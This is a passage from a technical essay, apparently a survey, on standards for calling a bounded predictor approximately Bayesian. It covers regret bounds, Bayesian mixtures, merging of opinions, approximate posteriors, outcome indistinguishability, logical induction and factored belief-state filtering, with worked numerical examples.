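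Averaging the log loss over steps is certain to hide some failures. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that have to copy a string of bits. They proved that if a transformer of a common type copies every opening segment of some infinite string with complete certainty, there are ever longer strings that it copies wrongly, while its average log loss on them tends to zero. One example is a long string of 0s that ends in a 1. In experiments with a small transformer and with Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply as the string grew, yet the average log loss moved closer to that for a string of only 0s.

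### Stricter versions

When the bit is repeated on a fixed schedule, worst-step closeness rules out the agent that forgets it, because the agent's error is one bit at every thousandth step. If instead a light comes on with probability one in a thousand at each step, and the next observation repeats the bit whenever it does, the agent's error is large only after histories in which the light has just come on. Averaged over histories, the error is equally small at every step, so the forgetful agent passes again.

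| Standard | Error if the bit matters every thousandth step | Error if the bit matters at random steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average closeness | 0.001 bits | about 0.001 bits |
| Worst-step closeness | 1 bit | about 0.001 bits |
| Worst-history closeness | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Sharan and colleagues suggest testing a predictor only at chosen steps, as one might test a language model on questions about a text instead of on every word. They also suggest giving more weight to less common observations. Either change could expose the forgetful agent. But someone has to decide in advance which steps matter, and they suspect that results like theirs also hold for some reweighted measures.

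Worst-history closeness does not require such a choice, but it is too demanding in rich worlds. The rare-coin reduction shows that, if P ≠ NP, no bounded agent can meet it in general, and an agent may fail it because of a history that will almost certainly never occur. An agent can meet the standard where exact filtering takes little computation, as it does for the machine and its alarm.

An agent that meets worst-history closeness must remember more than a short window whenever the distant past matters. Suppose its forecasts are within 0.001 bits of the exact filter's after every history. By the same reasoning as for exact predictors, if two histories leave the agent with the same memory, the true probabilities for the next ten steps can differ by a total variation distance of at most 0.12. The agent's memory must therefore distinguish any two histories whose near futures differ by more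 than that. This is evidence that the agent retains the information in a belief state, at least approximately, but a look-up table for whole histories would also meet this standard.

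## Total log loss over a whole sequence

A rare but recurring failure can leave an agent's average error low, but its losses add up over the sequence. After a million steps, the agent that forgets a random bit it needs at every thousandth step has a total log loss 1,000 bits higher than the exact filter's. This difference is the agent's cumulative regret. One could therefore call an agent approximately Bayesian if its cumulative regret stays small however long the sequence gets.

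### From single steps to sequences

Let *P* be the distribution over whole sequences that results from multiplying the exact filter's forecasts *p* together, and *Q* the one that results from the agent's forecasts *q*. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

$$\ln\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

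The left side is the agent's regret on this particular sequence, in nats. To get the expected regret, average both sides over the sequences that the reference model generates. For each term on the right, average over the next observation first, with the history held fixed. The result is the KL divergence between the two forecasts after that history. Averaging over histories then gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

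$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

The expected regret is therefore the divergence between the two distributions over whole sequences, and it equals the sum of the expected per-step divergences.

Even a divergence as small as 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps. Giving heads a probability of 0.57 when the coin is fair produces roughly this divergence. Since *e*^10 is about 22,000, a typical record of 1,000 tosses is about 22,000 times as probable under the exact forecasts as under the agent's. Someone who started with even odds on which predictor was right would then favour the exact filter by about 22,000 to 1. These odds vary a lot from record to record, and for the coin, about two thirds of records give odds between 200 to 1 and 2 million to 1.

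### How fast regret grows

Regret is bounded if its total never exceeds some fixed number. It is linear if it grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, so that the average error per step never falls to zero. It is usually called sublinear if it grows without limit but more slowly than the length of the sequence, so that the average error tends to zero.

Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm*, collect growth rates of regret for various classes of models. They measure regret against the best model in the class in hindsight, and the sequence can be arbitrary. For a smooth class with *d* unknown parameters, the lowest achievable regret after *T* steps is typically about (*d*/2) ln(*T*/*d*). For richer classes, regret grows as a power of *T*. One such class is renewal processes, in which the waiting times between events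 are independent draws from an unknown distribution.

| Growth | Example | Regret after 1,000 steps (nats) | Regret after 1,000,000 steps (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Mixture of 100 equally weighted models | at most 4.6 | at most 4.6 |
| Logarithmic | Coin with an unknown bias | about 3.5 | about 6.9 |
| Square root | Renewal process (ignoring constant factors) | 32 | 1,000 |
| Linear | Constant error of 0.01 nats per step | 10 | 10,000 |

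By the chain rule, any filter with a constant error per step has regret that grows linearly with the length of the sequence. This includes a predictor with a fixed short window whenever observations outside the window would still improve its predictions.

Linear growth is not always serious, however. Suppose an agent runs the exact filter for the machine and its alarm, but rounds each forecast to three decimal places. Each rounding adds at most about 0.0000006 nats to the regret, so after a million steps the regret is at most about 0.6 nats, a likelihood ratio of less than 2 to 1 in favour of the exact filter. The growth rate describes regret in the limit, so for an agent that makes a limited number of forecasts, the total regret over those forecasts is more informative.

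### The cost of not knowing the model

So far the exact filter has had the advantage of knowing the right model. An agent that does not know it can start with a list of candidate models and give each one a prior weight. Let *ν*ᵢ be the distribution over sequences according to model *i*, and *w*ᵢ its weight. The Bayesian mixture gives each sequence the probability

$$\xi(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

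Suppose the true model is *μ* and has weight *w*. All the terms in the sum are positive or zero, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true model. Hence *ξ* ≥ *wμ*, and taking logarithms gives

$$-\ln\xi(x_1,\dots,x_n)\le-\ln\mu(x_1,\dots,x_n)+\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The mixture's total log loss is therefore at most ln(1/*w*) higher than the true model's, for every sequence of any length. If the true model has a weight of one in a million, the difference is at most 13.8 nats. Ryabko (2019) points out in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* that the derivation doesn't require *μ* to have generated the data. The same bound holds relative to every model in the mixture, with *w* as that model's weight, whatever the source of the observations.

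The mixture is itself an exact filter for a world in which the hidden state includes which model is true, so it can be just as hard to compute. In the pseudorandom generator example, each of the 2^256 seeds is a candidate model, and the 256-bit bound does not help an agent that cannot run them all.

For a coin with an unknown bias, a prior that spreads smoothly over all biases gives each bias a weight of zero, so ln(1/*w*) is infinite. One solution is to mix a finite grid of biases. Wu and colleagues prove a general bound of 2*αT* + ln *N* for mixtures of this kind. Here *N* is the number of models on the grid, and every forecast in the class is within *α* of one on the grid. Their algorithm also moves the forecasts slightly away from 0 and 1. With 50 biases spaced 0.02 apart, *α* is 0.01 and the bound for 1,000 tosses is 20 + 3.9 = 23.9 nats. With 1,000 biases, it is 1 + 6.9 = 7.9 nats.

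A given grid does less well on longer sequences. Over a million tosses, the upper bound on the extra log loss for a grid of 50 biases is about 20,000 nats. The actual extra loss is much lower, about 200 nats if the true bias lies midway between two grid points near one half, but it still grows linearly with the number of tosses.

The smooth prior avoids the problem because it acts like a grid that becomes finer as the data accumulate. After *T* tosses, the observed frequency determines the bias only to within about 1/√*T*. This leaves about √*T* distinguishable biases, each with a prior weight of about 1/√*T*, so the extra log loss is about ln √*T* = ½ ln *T*.

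### What a finite total implies for later predictions

If the total divergence over an endless sequence is finite, the expected per-step divergences must tend to zero, because infinitely many divergences above any fixed positive size would add up to infinity. If the true model has a weight of 2^−20, the total is at most 13.9 nats, so at most 1,386 steps can have an expected divergence of 0.01 nats or more. The bound does not restrict when those steps occur, so some may come very late.

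A finite total also has consequences for forecasts about the distant future. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two forecasters who see the same data. One uses the true distribution, and the other gives positive probability to every event that is possible under it, a condition called absolute continuity. With probability one, the total variation distance between their forecasts for the entire remaining future tends to zero. Mathematicians call this the merging of opinions. A mixture that includes the true model with weight *w* satisfies the condition because it gives every event at least *w* times its true probability.

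Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, distinguish agreement about the whole future from weak merging, which requires agreement only about the next observation. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced weak merging. For a coin of unknown bias, Laplace's rule eventually gives nearly the right probability for the next toss. But because it comes from a smooth prior, it gives zero probability to the event that the long-run frequency of heads will be exactly one half. That event has probability one if the coin is fair. No finite number of tosses changes either probability, so Laplace's rule and a forecaster who knows the coin is fair never agree about the whole future. The regret of Laplace's rule grows without limit for the same reason, though only logarithmically.

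Absolute continuity is also necessary for merging, as *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves for sequences of zeros and ones. Ryabko adds that, along almost every sequence, the total variation distance for the whole future tends either to zero or to one.

Absolute continuity holds exactly when the per-step errors have a finite sum with probability one, according to a theorem of Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev that Huttegger and colleagues cite. The theorem applies when both predictors give every finite string of zeros and ones a positive probability. The error at each step is the squared Hellinger distance between the two predictors' probabilities *p* and *q* for the next outcome. This distance is the sum over outcomes of (√*p* − √*q*)², and it never exceeds the KL divergence in nats.

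A predictor whose error stays above some fixed size, however small, therefore never merges with the exact filter. Even when their next-step predictions are always close, the two can assign completely different probabilities to an event that depends on the whole sequence. One such event is that the ratio of the filter's probability for everything so far to the predictor's grows without limit. The filter assigns this event probability one. Under the predictor, the chance that the ratio ever reaches *K* is at most 1/*K*, so unlimited growth has probability zero.

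### When approximate posteriors keep regret low

Most agents that use Bayesian methods on large problems replace the exact posterior with an approximation and use that approximation for every forecast. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (Ohn, 2026) shows that the regret can grow much more slowly than it would if the approximation errors added up.

Ohn considers an agent that learns a fixed parameter. Two distances matter at each step *t*. The first, *ε*ₜ, is the typical distance between the exact posterior and the true parameter, and it shrinks as the posterior concentrates. The second, *α*ₜ, is the distance between the approximate posterior and the exact one. Both are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Under Ohn's conditions, the approximation adds at most a constant times

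$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(\varepsilon_t\alpha_t+\alpha_t^2\right)$$

to the expected regret. The error *α*ₜ thus counts for less as the posterior narrows.

Expected loss is lowest at the true parameter and nearly flat around it, so the excess loss grows roughly with the square of the estimate's distance from the truth. Suppose an approximation moves an estimate 0.01 further from the truth. The squared distance rises by 0.0021 if the estimate was 0.10 away, but by only 0.0003 if it was 0.01 away.

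In many standard problems, *ε*ₜ shrinks as 1/√*t*. If *α*ₜ shrinks at the same rate, then, ignoring constants, Ohn's sum after a million steps is about 29, while the sum of the errors *α*ₜ themselves is about 2,000. The first total grows as ln *T* and the second as √*T*. Ohn notes that earlier general guarantees for approximate methods were of the second, weaker kind, apart from one special case.

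One application uses a Langevin algorithm, which repeatedly moves a parameter towards lower total loss and adds random noise, so that the parameter ends up as a sample from approximately the right posterior. For a family of models that includes regularised logistic regression, the algorithm achieves regret of order ln *T*. The number of moves needed for each new observation grows only polynomially. A bounded agent, as defined here, can therefore meet this standard of regret for these models.

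Another application saves memory. Each observation belongs to one of infinitely many categories, and each category has its own parameter. The agent updates its beliefs only for the first *m* categories and leaves the others at the prior. Suppose category *j* appears with frequency proportional to 1/*j*², and the parameters have what Ohn calls smoothness one, meaning that they approach zero quickly enough as *j* grows. After a million observations, an exact Bayesian would store statistics for on the order of 1,000 categories. Updating around 16 is enough to keep the best possible growth rate, again ignoring constants, and leaves the agent's total log loss hardly any worse.

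Ohn's third example concerns a compressed version of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of an unknown curve. The regret can grow at the right rate there even if the KL divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors does not vanish. An approximation can therefore have low regret while its posterior remains clearly different from the exact one, as measured by KL divergence.

Ohn excludes adversarial data and assumes a fixed true parameter on which the posterior can concentrate. When a filter tracks a changing hidden state, the posterior usually doesn't concentrate. The machine can break down or recover at any time, so the exact belief never settles, and *ε*ₜ stays roughly constant. The product then shrinks only if the approximation keeps improving. Concentration therefore helps an agent that is learning which world it is in, but does little for one that already knows the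 world and has to follow its current state.

### Small total error and failure in rare environments

Suppose an agent's distribution over infinite sequences has a total KL divergence of at most *η* = 0.01 bits from a Bayesian mixture, which is an extremely strict standard. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how such an agent performs in one environment that the mixture includes with weight *w*.

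They prove that its total divergence from the true environment is at most

$$\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

bits. The first term is the familiar cost of identifying the environment. The second arises because a history can be up to 1/*w* times as probable in the true environment as under the mixture, so an error there can count for up to 1/*w* times as much. If *w* is 2^−20, the first term is 20 bits and the second is 0.01 × 1,048,576, or about 10,500 bits. With the factor in front, the bound is about 16,600 bits.

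Li and Teng show that errors of this size can occur. They take a prefix (the opening part of a sequence) that is rare under the mixture but certain in one environment, and make the forecasts that follow it worse. For example, suppose there are 2^20 equally likely environments, one for each string of 20 bits, and each environment repeats its string forever. The exact mixture loses one bit at each of the first 20 steps and then predicts perfectly. An altered mixture makes the same forecasts, except that after one particular string it gives each outcome a probability of one half for the next 10,485 steps.

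In the environment with that string, the changed predictor loses 10,485 extra bits. But the mixture gives that environment a probability of one in 1,048,576, so the expected extra loss is just under 0.01 bits. The predictor's average total loss across all environments is therefore 20.01 bits instead of 20, which meets the standard. An evaluator drawing environments at random would expect to see this one about once in a million draws.

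The extra loss, averaged over environments according to their weights, equals the divergence between the mixture and the predictor, so it is at most *η*. A predictor can therefore be almost perfectly Bayesian on average over its reference model and still fail badly in an environment to which that model gives positive weight. In Solomonoff's theory of universal prediction, where an environment whose shortest program has *K* bits gets a weight of about 2^−*K*, the worst-case extra loss grows in proportion to *η*2^*K*.

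Li and Teng suggest that this may help explain why language models do well on average across benchmarks but poorly on some rare tasks. That is possible, but the theorem shows only that such failures can occur even when the total error is small. Experiments are needed to tell whether training produces them.

A partial remedy is to give important but rare environments more weight in training. Suppose an engineer draws 10% of the training sequences from one such family of environments, and the new predictor is again within 0.01 bits of the new mixture. By the same theory, its average total loss on that family is at most about 5.4 bits above that of a Bayesian mixture designed for the family alone, however rare the family originally was. But the engineer has to know in advance which environments are important.

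### When no mixture over the class succeeds

Bayesian mixtures over a finite or countable list of models predict nearly as well as any model on the list. For larger classes, they can fail. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) constructs a class for which some predictor has sublinear regret but every Bayesian mixture over the class has linear regret.

The construction uses a coin that lands heads one third of the time. It assigns an expert to each infinite sequence whose long-run frequency of heads is close enough to one third. The expert forecasts heads with probability one third as long as the observations match its sequence. After the first mismatch, it predicts a third symbol, "2", forever. The design is odd because each expert depends on one particular sequence but, before a mismatch, is as uncertain about the next toss as someone who knows only the coin's bias.

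Suppose the observations follow one of the sequences. Its expert loses about 0.918 bits per step, the entropy of the coin. A predictor that ignores the experts and always forecasts heads with probability one third does equally well. (Ryabko adds two more components to this predictor so that it also copes with sequences that switch to endless 2s.)

A mixture over the experts has two sources of log loss. The forecasts of the experts that have been right so far lose 0.918 bits per step. The rest of the loss comes from the prior weight placed on experts that turn out to be wrong. There are so many sequences that, whatever the prior, the weight on those that match the first *T* observations shrinks on average at least as fast as 2^(−0.918*T*). The total loss is 1.837 bits per step, which is worse than giving all three symbols equal probability. After 1,000 steps the mixture's regret is about 918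 bits.

Ryabko stresses that the result is not a comparison between Bayesian methods and others. The successful predictor is itself a mixture of three components, though they lie outside the given class, and other methods that combine the experts' forecasts appear to fail too. The result also requires that no member of the class generates the data. Ryabko's 2019 book proves that if the true distribution is in the class, then for any predictor, some mixture over the class has an expected total loss at most about 8 log₂ *n* bits higher than that predictor's after *n* steps, ignoring smaller terms. For a million steps this is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per step. He concludes that it is better to choose a class large enough to contain the true distribution, even if prediction within it is hard.

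An agent may update perfectly over the hypothesis class it was given and still predict badly because the class is wrong, so high regret is not always evidence against Bayesian updating.

### Whether bounded agents can meet the standard

Bounded regret excludes many predictors that pass a test of average closeness, including the forgetful agent and every short-window predictor with a persistent error. But it allows a limited number of bad mistakes. An agent allowed 20 bits of regret could forget 20 random bits, each of which mattered only once.

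The standard can be met when exact filtering takes little compute, and Ohn's results extend sublinear regret to some cases where computing the exact posterior takes a lot. It cannot feasibly be met in other worlds, such as that of the pseudorandom generator.

Training can also fail to find a good predictor that the agent is able to represent. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study learners whose class of models does not contain the true distribution. A bounded agent in a rich world will often be in this position, because it cannot run the exact filter. Suppose the best model in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of *ε*² from the true distribution over whole sequences. Training on next-token log loss can select a different model, whose squared distance grows in proportion to *ε*² times the sequence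 length until it is near its maximum.

For example, one model might match the truth on 999 sequences out of 1,000 but lose an extra 5 nats per step on the remaining one. Another might lose an extra 0.004 nats per step on every sequence. The first model's average excess is 0.005 nats per step, so the second has the lower average log loss. Yet on 999 of the 1,000 sequences, the first model does better, by 4 nats over 1,000 steps.

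Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can lead to this growth. A more elaborate estimator avoids it but is computationally impractical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth entirely, even for a simple class of linear models. With only two possible tokens, an efficient algorithm can reduce it by any constant factor. Ordinary training on log loss avoids this growth if the model class contains the true distribution.

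### Low regret without updating a prior

Even the lowest possible regret does not require Bayesian updating. For coins with an unknown bias, a rule called normalised maximum likelihood achieves it. The rule fixes the number of tosses in advance and finds the highest probability that any bias gives to each possible sequence. It then divides these probabilities by their sum to form a distribution over sequences.

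With two tosses, the highest probabilities are 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails, and ¼ for each mixed sequence. Their total, called the Shtarkov sum, is 2.5. The rule therefore gives two heads a probability of 0.4 and heads followed by tails a probability of 0.1. Its regret against the best bias in hindsight is ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats, on every sequence, and no predictor has a lower worst-case regret. For long sequences this regret grows as ½ ln *T*, the same rate as for a good Bayesian mixture.

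After a first head, the rule gives a second head a probability of 0.8 when it is set up for two tosses, but 0.795 when it is set up for three. An agent with a fixed prior over the coin's bias would give the same probability however many tosses remained. One can always describe the rule's forecasts for a given length as exact Bayesian updating in some specially constructed model, but the procedure that produces them has no prior over biases to update.

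## Closeness as judged by an observer with limited computation

Every efficient agent does badly on the output of a pseudorandom generator if we judge it by how far its forecasts are from the exact filter's. Under another approach, an agent's forecasts are good enough if no efficient procedure can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn from those forecasts, or profit by betting against the forecasts.

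### The next-bit test

Cryptographers have judged pseudorandom generators this way since the early 1980s. A generator passes the next-bit test if no efficient algorithm, given the earlier bits but not the seed, can predict the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. Andrew Yao showed that a generator that passes this test also passes every other efficient test of randomness.

His proof turns any successful test into a predictor. Suppose a test accepts 50% of truly random million-bit strings but 60% of the generator's. Consider strings that begin with *i* bits from the generator and continue with random ones. As *i* goes from zero to a million, the acceptance rate rises by 0.1, so at some position one more generator bit raises it by at least 0.0000001. A predictor for that position fills in the next bit and all later ones at random, then runs the test. It keeps its guess for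 the next bit if the test accepts and switches if not, which gives a success rate of at least 0.5000001. Even this small advantage counts as a failure of the generator, because it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the length of the string.

If an agent forecasts one half for every bit from a generator that passes every efficient test, and accepts bets at even odds, no efficient gambler can expect a noticeable profit, although one who knew the seed would win every bet. But once the exact filter has identified the seed, it assigns probability 1 to the correct next bit, and only a forecast that favoured the wrong bit would be further from that than one half is.

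The same forecast fails for the machine and its alarm. It implies that two successive observations match half the time, but they match with probability 0.644, a difference anyone can detect by counting matches.

### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turned this idea into a general standard for predictors. Nature draws an individual *i*, such as a patient, and the predictor gives a probability for a yes-or-no outcome, such as surviving for five years. A tester *A* receives the individual's description together with either the real outcome *o*\* or an outcome *õ* drawn at random with the predicted probability. The predictor passes if, for every tester in a chosen class,

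$$\Big|\Pr[A(i,o^{*})=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o)=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

In filtering, the individual is a history and the outcome is the next observation. For the machine, a predictor that remembers only the last observation passes every test that uses only the last observation and the next one. It can fail a test that also uses the observation before those. One such test accepts if the last two observations matched and the next one matches them too, or if they differed and the next one switches again. This test accepts 61.5% of the time with real outcomes and 54.1% with the predictor's, so the predictor fails for any ε below 0.074.

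The computation needed to pass the tests depends on what information the testers receive. In the table below, *s* is the size of the testers' circuits, *d* is the length of an individual's description, and *c* is a constant that may differ between rows.

| What the tester sees besides the individual and the outcome | Size of circuit that is always enough for the predictor |
|---|---|
| Nothing | *c* × *s*/ε² |
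| The forecast for that individual | *c* × *s*/ε² |
| Forecasts for up to *q* individuals of the tester's choice | *s* × *q*^(*c*/ε²) |
| The predictor's program | *d*^(2^(*c*/ε²)), for testers of polynomial size |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated nature is. Dwork and colleagues build the predictor by repeated correction. They start with any forecasts and look for a tester that can tell the predicted outcomes from the real ones. If they find one, they adjust the forecasts in the direction it reveals. Each correction brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount, so the process stops after about 1/ε² corrections. The finished predictor is roughly a sum of that many testers, which explains the sizes in the first two rows.

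If testers can query the predictor *q* times, each correction enlarges it more, because the new predictor must contain *q* copies of the old one. With ten queries and an ε of 0.1, the bound on the predictor's size is around 10^100 times the size of a tester, ignoring constants in the exponent. Dwork and colleagues give evidence that some such growth is unavoidable, using the problem of counting cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all directly connected to each other. A tester can use the predictor's answers about small cliques to check its answers about slightly larger ones. Passing a chain of quick testers can therefore require the predictor to solve a problem that none of them could solve alone.

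The table also shows only that a suitable predictor exists. Finding one requires data and can require a search through all the testers. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) establishes the smallest number of examples that suffices for a finite family of tests, up to logarithmic factors. However, a method that needs few examples can still need a lot of computing time.

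The guarantee covers only outcomes, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor can pass while its forecasts are far from the true probabilities. They also consider a stricter standard, in which the tester receives real outcomes along with either the true probabilities or the predicted ones. Very simple testers can then force the predictions to be numerically close to the true probabilities. In the generator's case, a tester could tell the two apart because the true probabilities are all zero or one and the predicted ones are all one half.

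Forecasts that pass these tests can still be useful. If testers see the forecast, the standard is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. For example, about 30% of the people in each group who receive a forecast of 0.3 should have the outcome. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes how this leads to omniprediction, where a single set of forecasts can be used with many loss functions and does about as well on each as the best rule in a benchmark class.

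### From single outcomes to long passages

A test of single outcomes can miss rare failures. Suppose an early bit recurs at random, about once in a thousand steps, and the agent has forgotten it. A tester who checks a single outcome against the bit has an advantage of only 0.0005 against the agent. But a tester with a record of 10,000 steps would see about ten repetitions, all matching the bit, and the agent's forecasts give ten matches a probability of about 0.001.

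*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if a language model minimises next-token log loss, even approximately, no recurrent network of bounded size can distinguish its *k*-token continuations from those in the training data.

One reason log loss helps is that a successful distinguisher can be used to improve the model. If its acceptance rate is δ higher for real continuations than for the model's, shifting probability towards the continuations it accepts can lower the expected log loss by at least 2δ² nats per passage. An advantage of δ = 0.1 gives a reduction of at least 0.02 nats. So if a model's loss is within 0.02 nats of the lowest its architecture can reach, no distinguisher has an advantage above 0.1, provided the architecture can represent the corrected model.

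### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

In the coin worlds, the exact forecast after the light comes on follows mathematically from what the agent already knows. An agent that has not had time to compute it is uncertain about a logical fact, and standard probability theory does not allow such uncertainty. It requires *B* to be at least as probable as *A* whenever *A* implies *B*. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every truth of arithmetic, a perfect Bayesian is certain of every digit of π.

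*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners who lack this certainty. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 70 cents. Each day, a slow deductive process, such as a program that lists theorems, publishes more proofs. Traders see the prices and place orders using strategies computable in time polynomial in the number of days so far.

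A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. Its possible gains and losses are those it would have under any assignment of truth values that the published proofs have not yet ruled out. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. The trader would risk only what it spent before the proof appeared, and would gain 50 cents every day afterward. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

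Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard. On each day *n*, it combines a growing list of traders into one, limiting each trader's budget and giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−*n* dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices. The combined trader's total gain therefore never reaches $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no trader can.

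A logical inductor's prices converge to a coherent probability distribution, and they become reasonable before the statements being priced are proved or disproved. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is 7" on day *n* approaches 10 cents, because a trader could profit from any persistent deviation.

These guarantees describe only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days never affects whether a reasoner is a logical inductor, so an observer could not tell from a million days of prices whether a reasoner met the standard. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function can bound how long the price of a theorem takes to get close to $1. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory lacks usable estimates of how much computation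 a reasoner needs.

A logical inductor also cannot run in polynomial time if its traders can use any polynomial amount of time. A trader could then calculate the day's prices in advance and trade on a statement such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents", buying if the statement is true and selling if it is false. Weaker traders allow faster inductors, so a bounded agent can hope to meet the standard only against traders with less computing power than it has.

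### Testing advice by following it

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) makes this relation between the agent and its critics precise for agents that choose between options. At each step, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each critic is a hypothesis that recommends an option and promises a reward.

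The agent must satisfy two conditions. First, in the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that at each step an agent chooses between receiving a remote binary digit of π and receiving a known amount *x*, with new values of both each time. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit. The hypothesis "take *x* and expect *x*" is always correct, so the agent's estimate of its reward must eventually be at least *x*. If the digits are unpredictable, taking the digit pays 0.5 on average, which is 0.01 more than the hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.49" predicts. The estimate must therefore also reach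 at least 0.49 and, by the same argument, every other value below one half. Since the estimates must not exceed the rewards on average, the agent has to learn to take the digit when *x* is below one half and to take *x* when it is above.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid for control, and the winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, but each gets a small allowance so that losses never exclude it permanently. A hypothesis that bids 0.9 for the digit's reward loses 0.4 on average each time it wins. Under one of their allowance schedules, the first hypothesis on the list receives about 14 units over a million steps, enough for about 36 such losses.

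If every hypothesis takes at most on the order of *g*(*t*) time at step *t*, the auction takes longer only by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent can meet the standard within *g*(*t*) time. A bounded agent can therefore meet the standard for hypotheses that run in quadratic time, for example, but again only in the long run.

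Unlike low regret, this standard does not depend on the reward an untaken option would have given. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses option B and 0 otherwise, while B always gives one half. A deterministic agent that always chooses B gets as much reward as it can, but has a regret of one half at every step.

### Whether "approximately Bayesian" is still the right name

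One argument for keeping the name is that these standards extend the ordinary ones. With no limit on the testers, the largest advantage any of them can have in a test of single outcomes is the total variation distance between the real and predicted outcomes, averaged over histories. Tighter limits on the testers give progressively weaker versions of that distance. If the reference model generates the observations, the exact filter's predicted outcomes have the same distribution as the real ones, so the testers cannot distinguish an agent that passes from the exact filter.

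The betting standards also come from a classic argument for Bayesianism. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability on the grounds that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose odds violate them. But a bookmaker can also guarantee a profit by knowing a logical fact that the agent does not, so by this argument agents must know all of logic. A natural repair is to limit the bookmaker's computation. Garrabrant and colleagues show that something like conditioning is still possible. Dividing a logical inductor's price for "*A* and *B*" by its price for *B*, and capping the result at 1, gives a logical inductor that takes *B* as an additional axiom. The cap is needed because the price of "*A* and *B*" may exceed that of *B* on any particular day, for example at 12 cents and 1 cent.

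However, these criteria do not compare the agent's forecasts with the posterior. Outcome indistinguishability involves no prior or hidden state, and the predictor that Dwork and colleagues build is a collection of corrections, with no belief to update. Oesterheld and colleagues present their theory as an alternative to Bayesian decision theory. The verdict can also change while the agent and its world stay the same. For example, if someone publishes the generator's seed, a tester who knows it can immediately refute the constant forecast.

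The case against calling the constant forecaster approximately Bayesian seems stronger. The phrase should describe how a forecaster updates, but this one makes the same predictions as someone who starts with equal probability on every seed and never updates. "Indistinguishable from the exact filter by testers of a given size" is more accurate and makes no claim about beliefs.

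## Closeness of belief states

An agent can satisfy every efficient tester without having beliefs about hidden states, but many engineered agents do store such beliefs explicitly. Software that tracks a robot or a vehicle usually stores a probability distribution over hidden states and updates it after each observation, approximating where the exact calculation would take too long. For such agents, we can require the stored distribution to be close to the exact belief state, in addition to requiring good forecasts. The main worry is that each update starts from the previous approximation, so small errors might build up until the stored distribution is far from the exact one.

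### Projecting back to independent parts

Boyen and Koller designed a filter for systems with many parts, such as the factory. It stores a separate belief about each group of variables and treats the groups as independent. At each step, it updates the combined belief as the exact filter would, which usually makes the groups correlated. It then keeps only the distribution for each group, which discards the correlations between groups.

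This last operation is a projection. Of all distributions that treat the groups as independent, it picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the updated belief. In the example of two machines with a shared alarm, the filter would store a fault probability of 2/3 for each machine, and the projection would cost 0.17 nats. In their follow-up, Boyen and Koller show that this cost equals the mutual information between the groups, so it is small if the groups interact weakly. (This is the cost relative to the filter's own belief just before the projection. They expect the cost relative to the exact belief state to be similar, but do not prove it.)

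### Why the errors need not pile up

Suppose the exact belief in a fault is 0.74 and an approximate filter's belief is 0.5. The table shows how both beliefs change when they are updated exactly through one observation and one transition.

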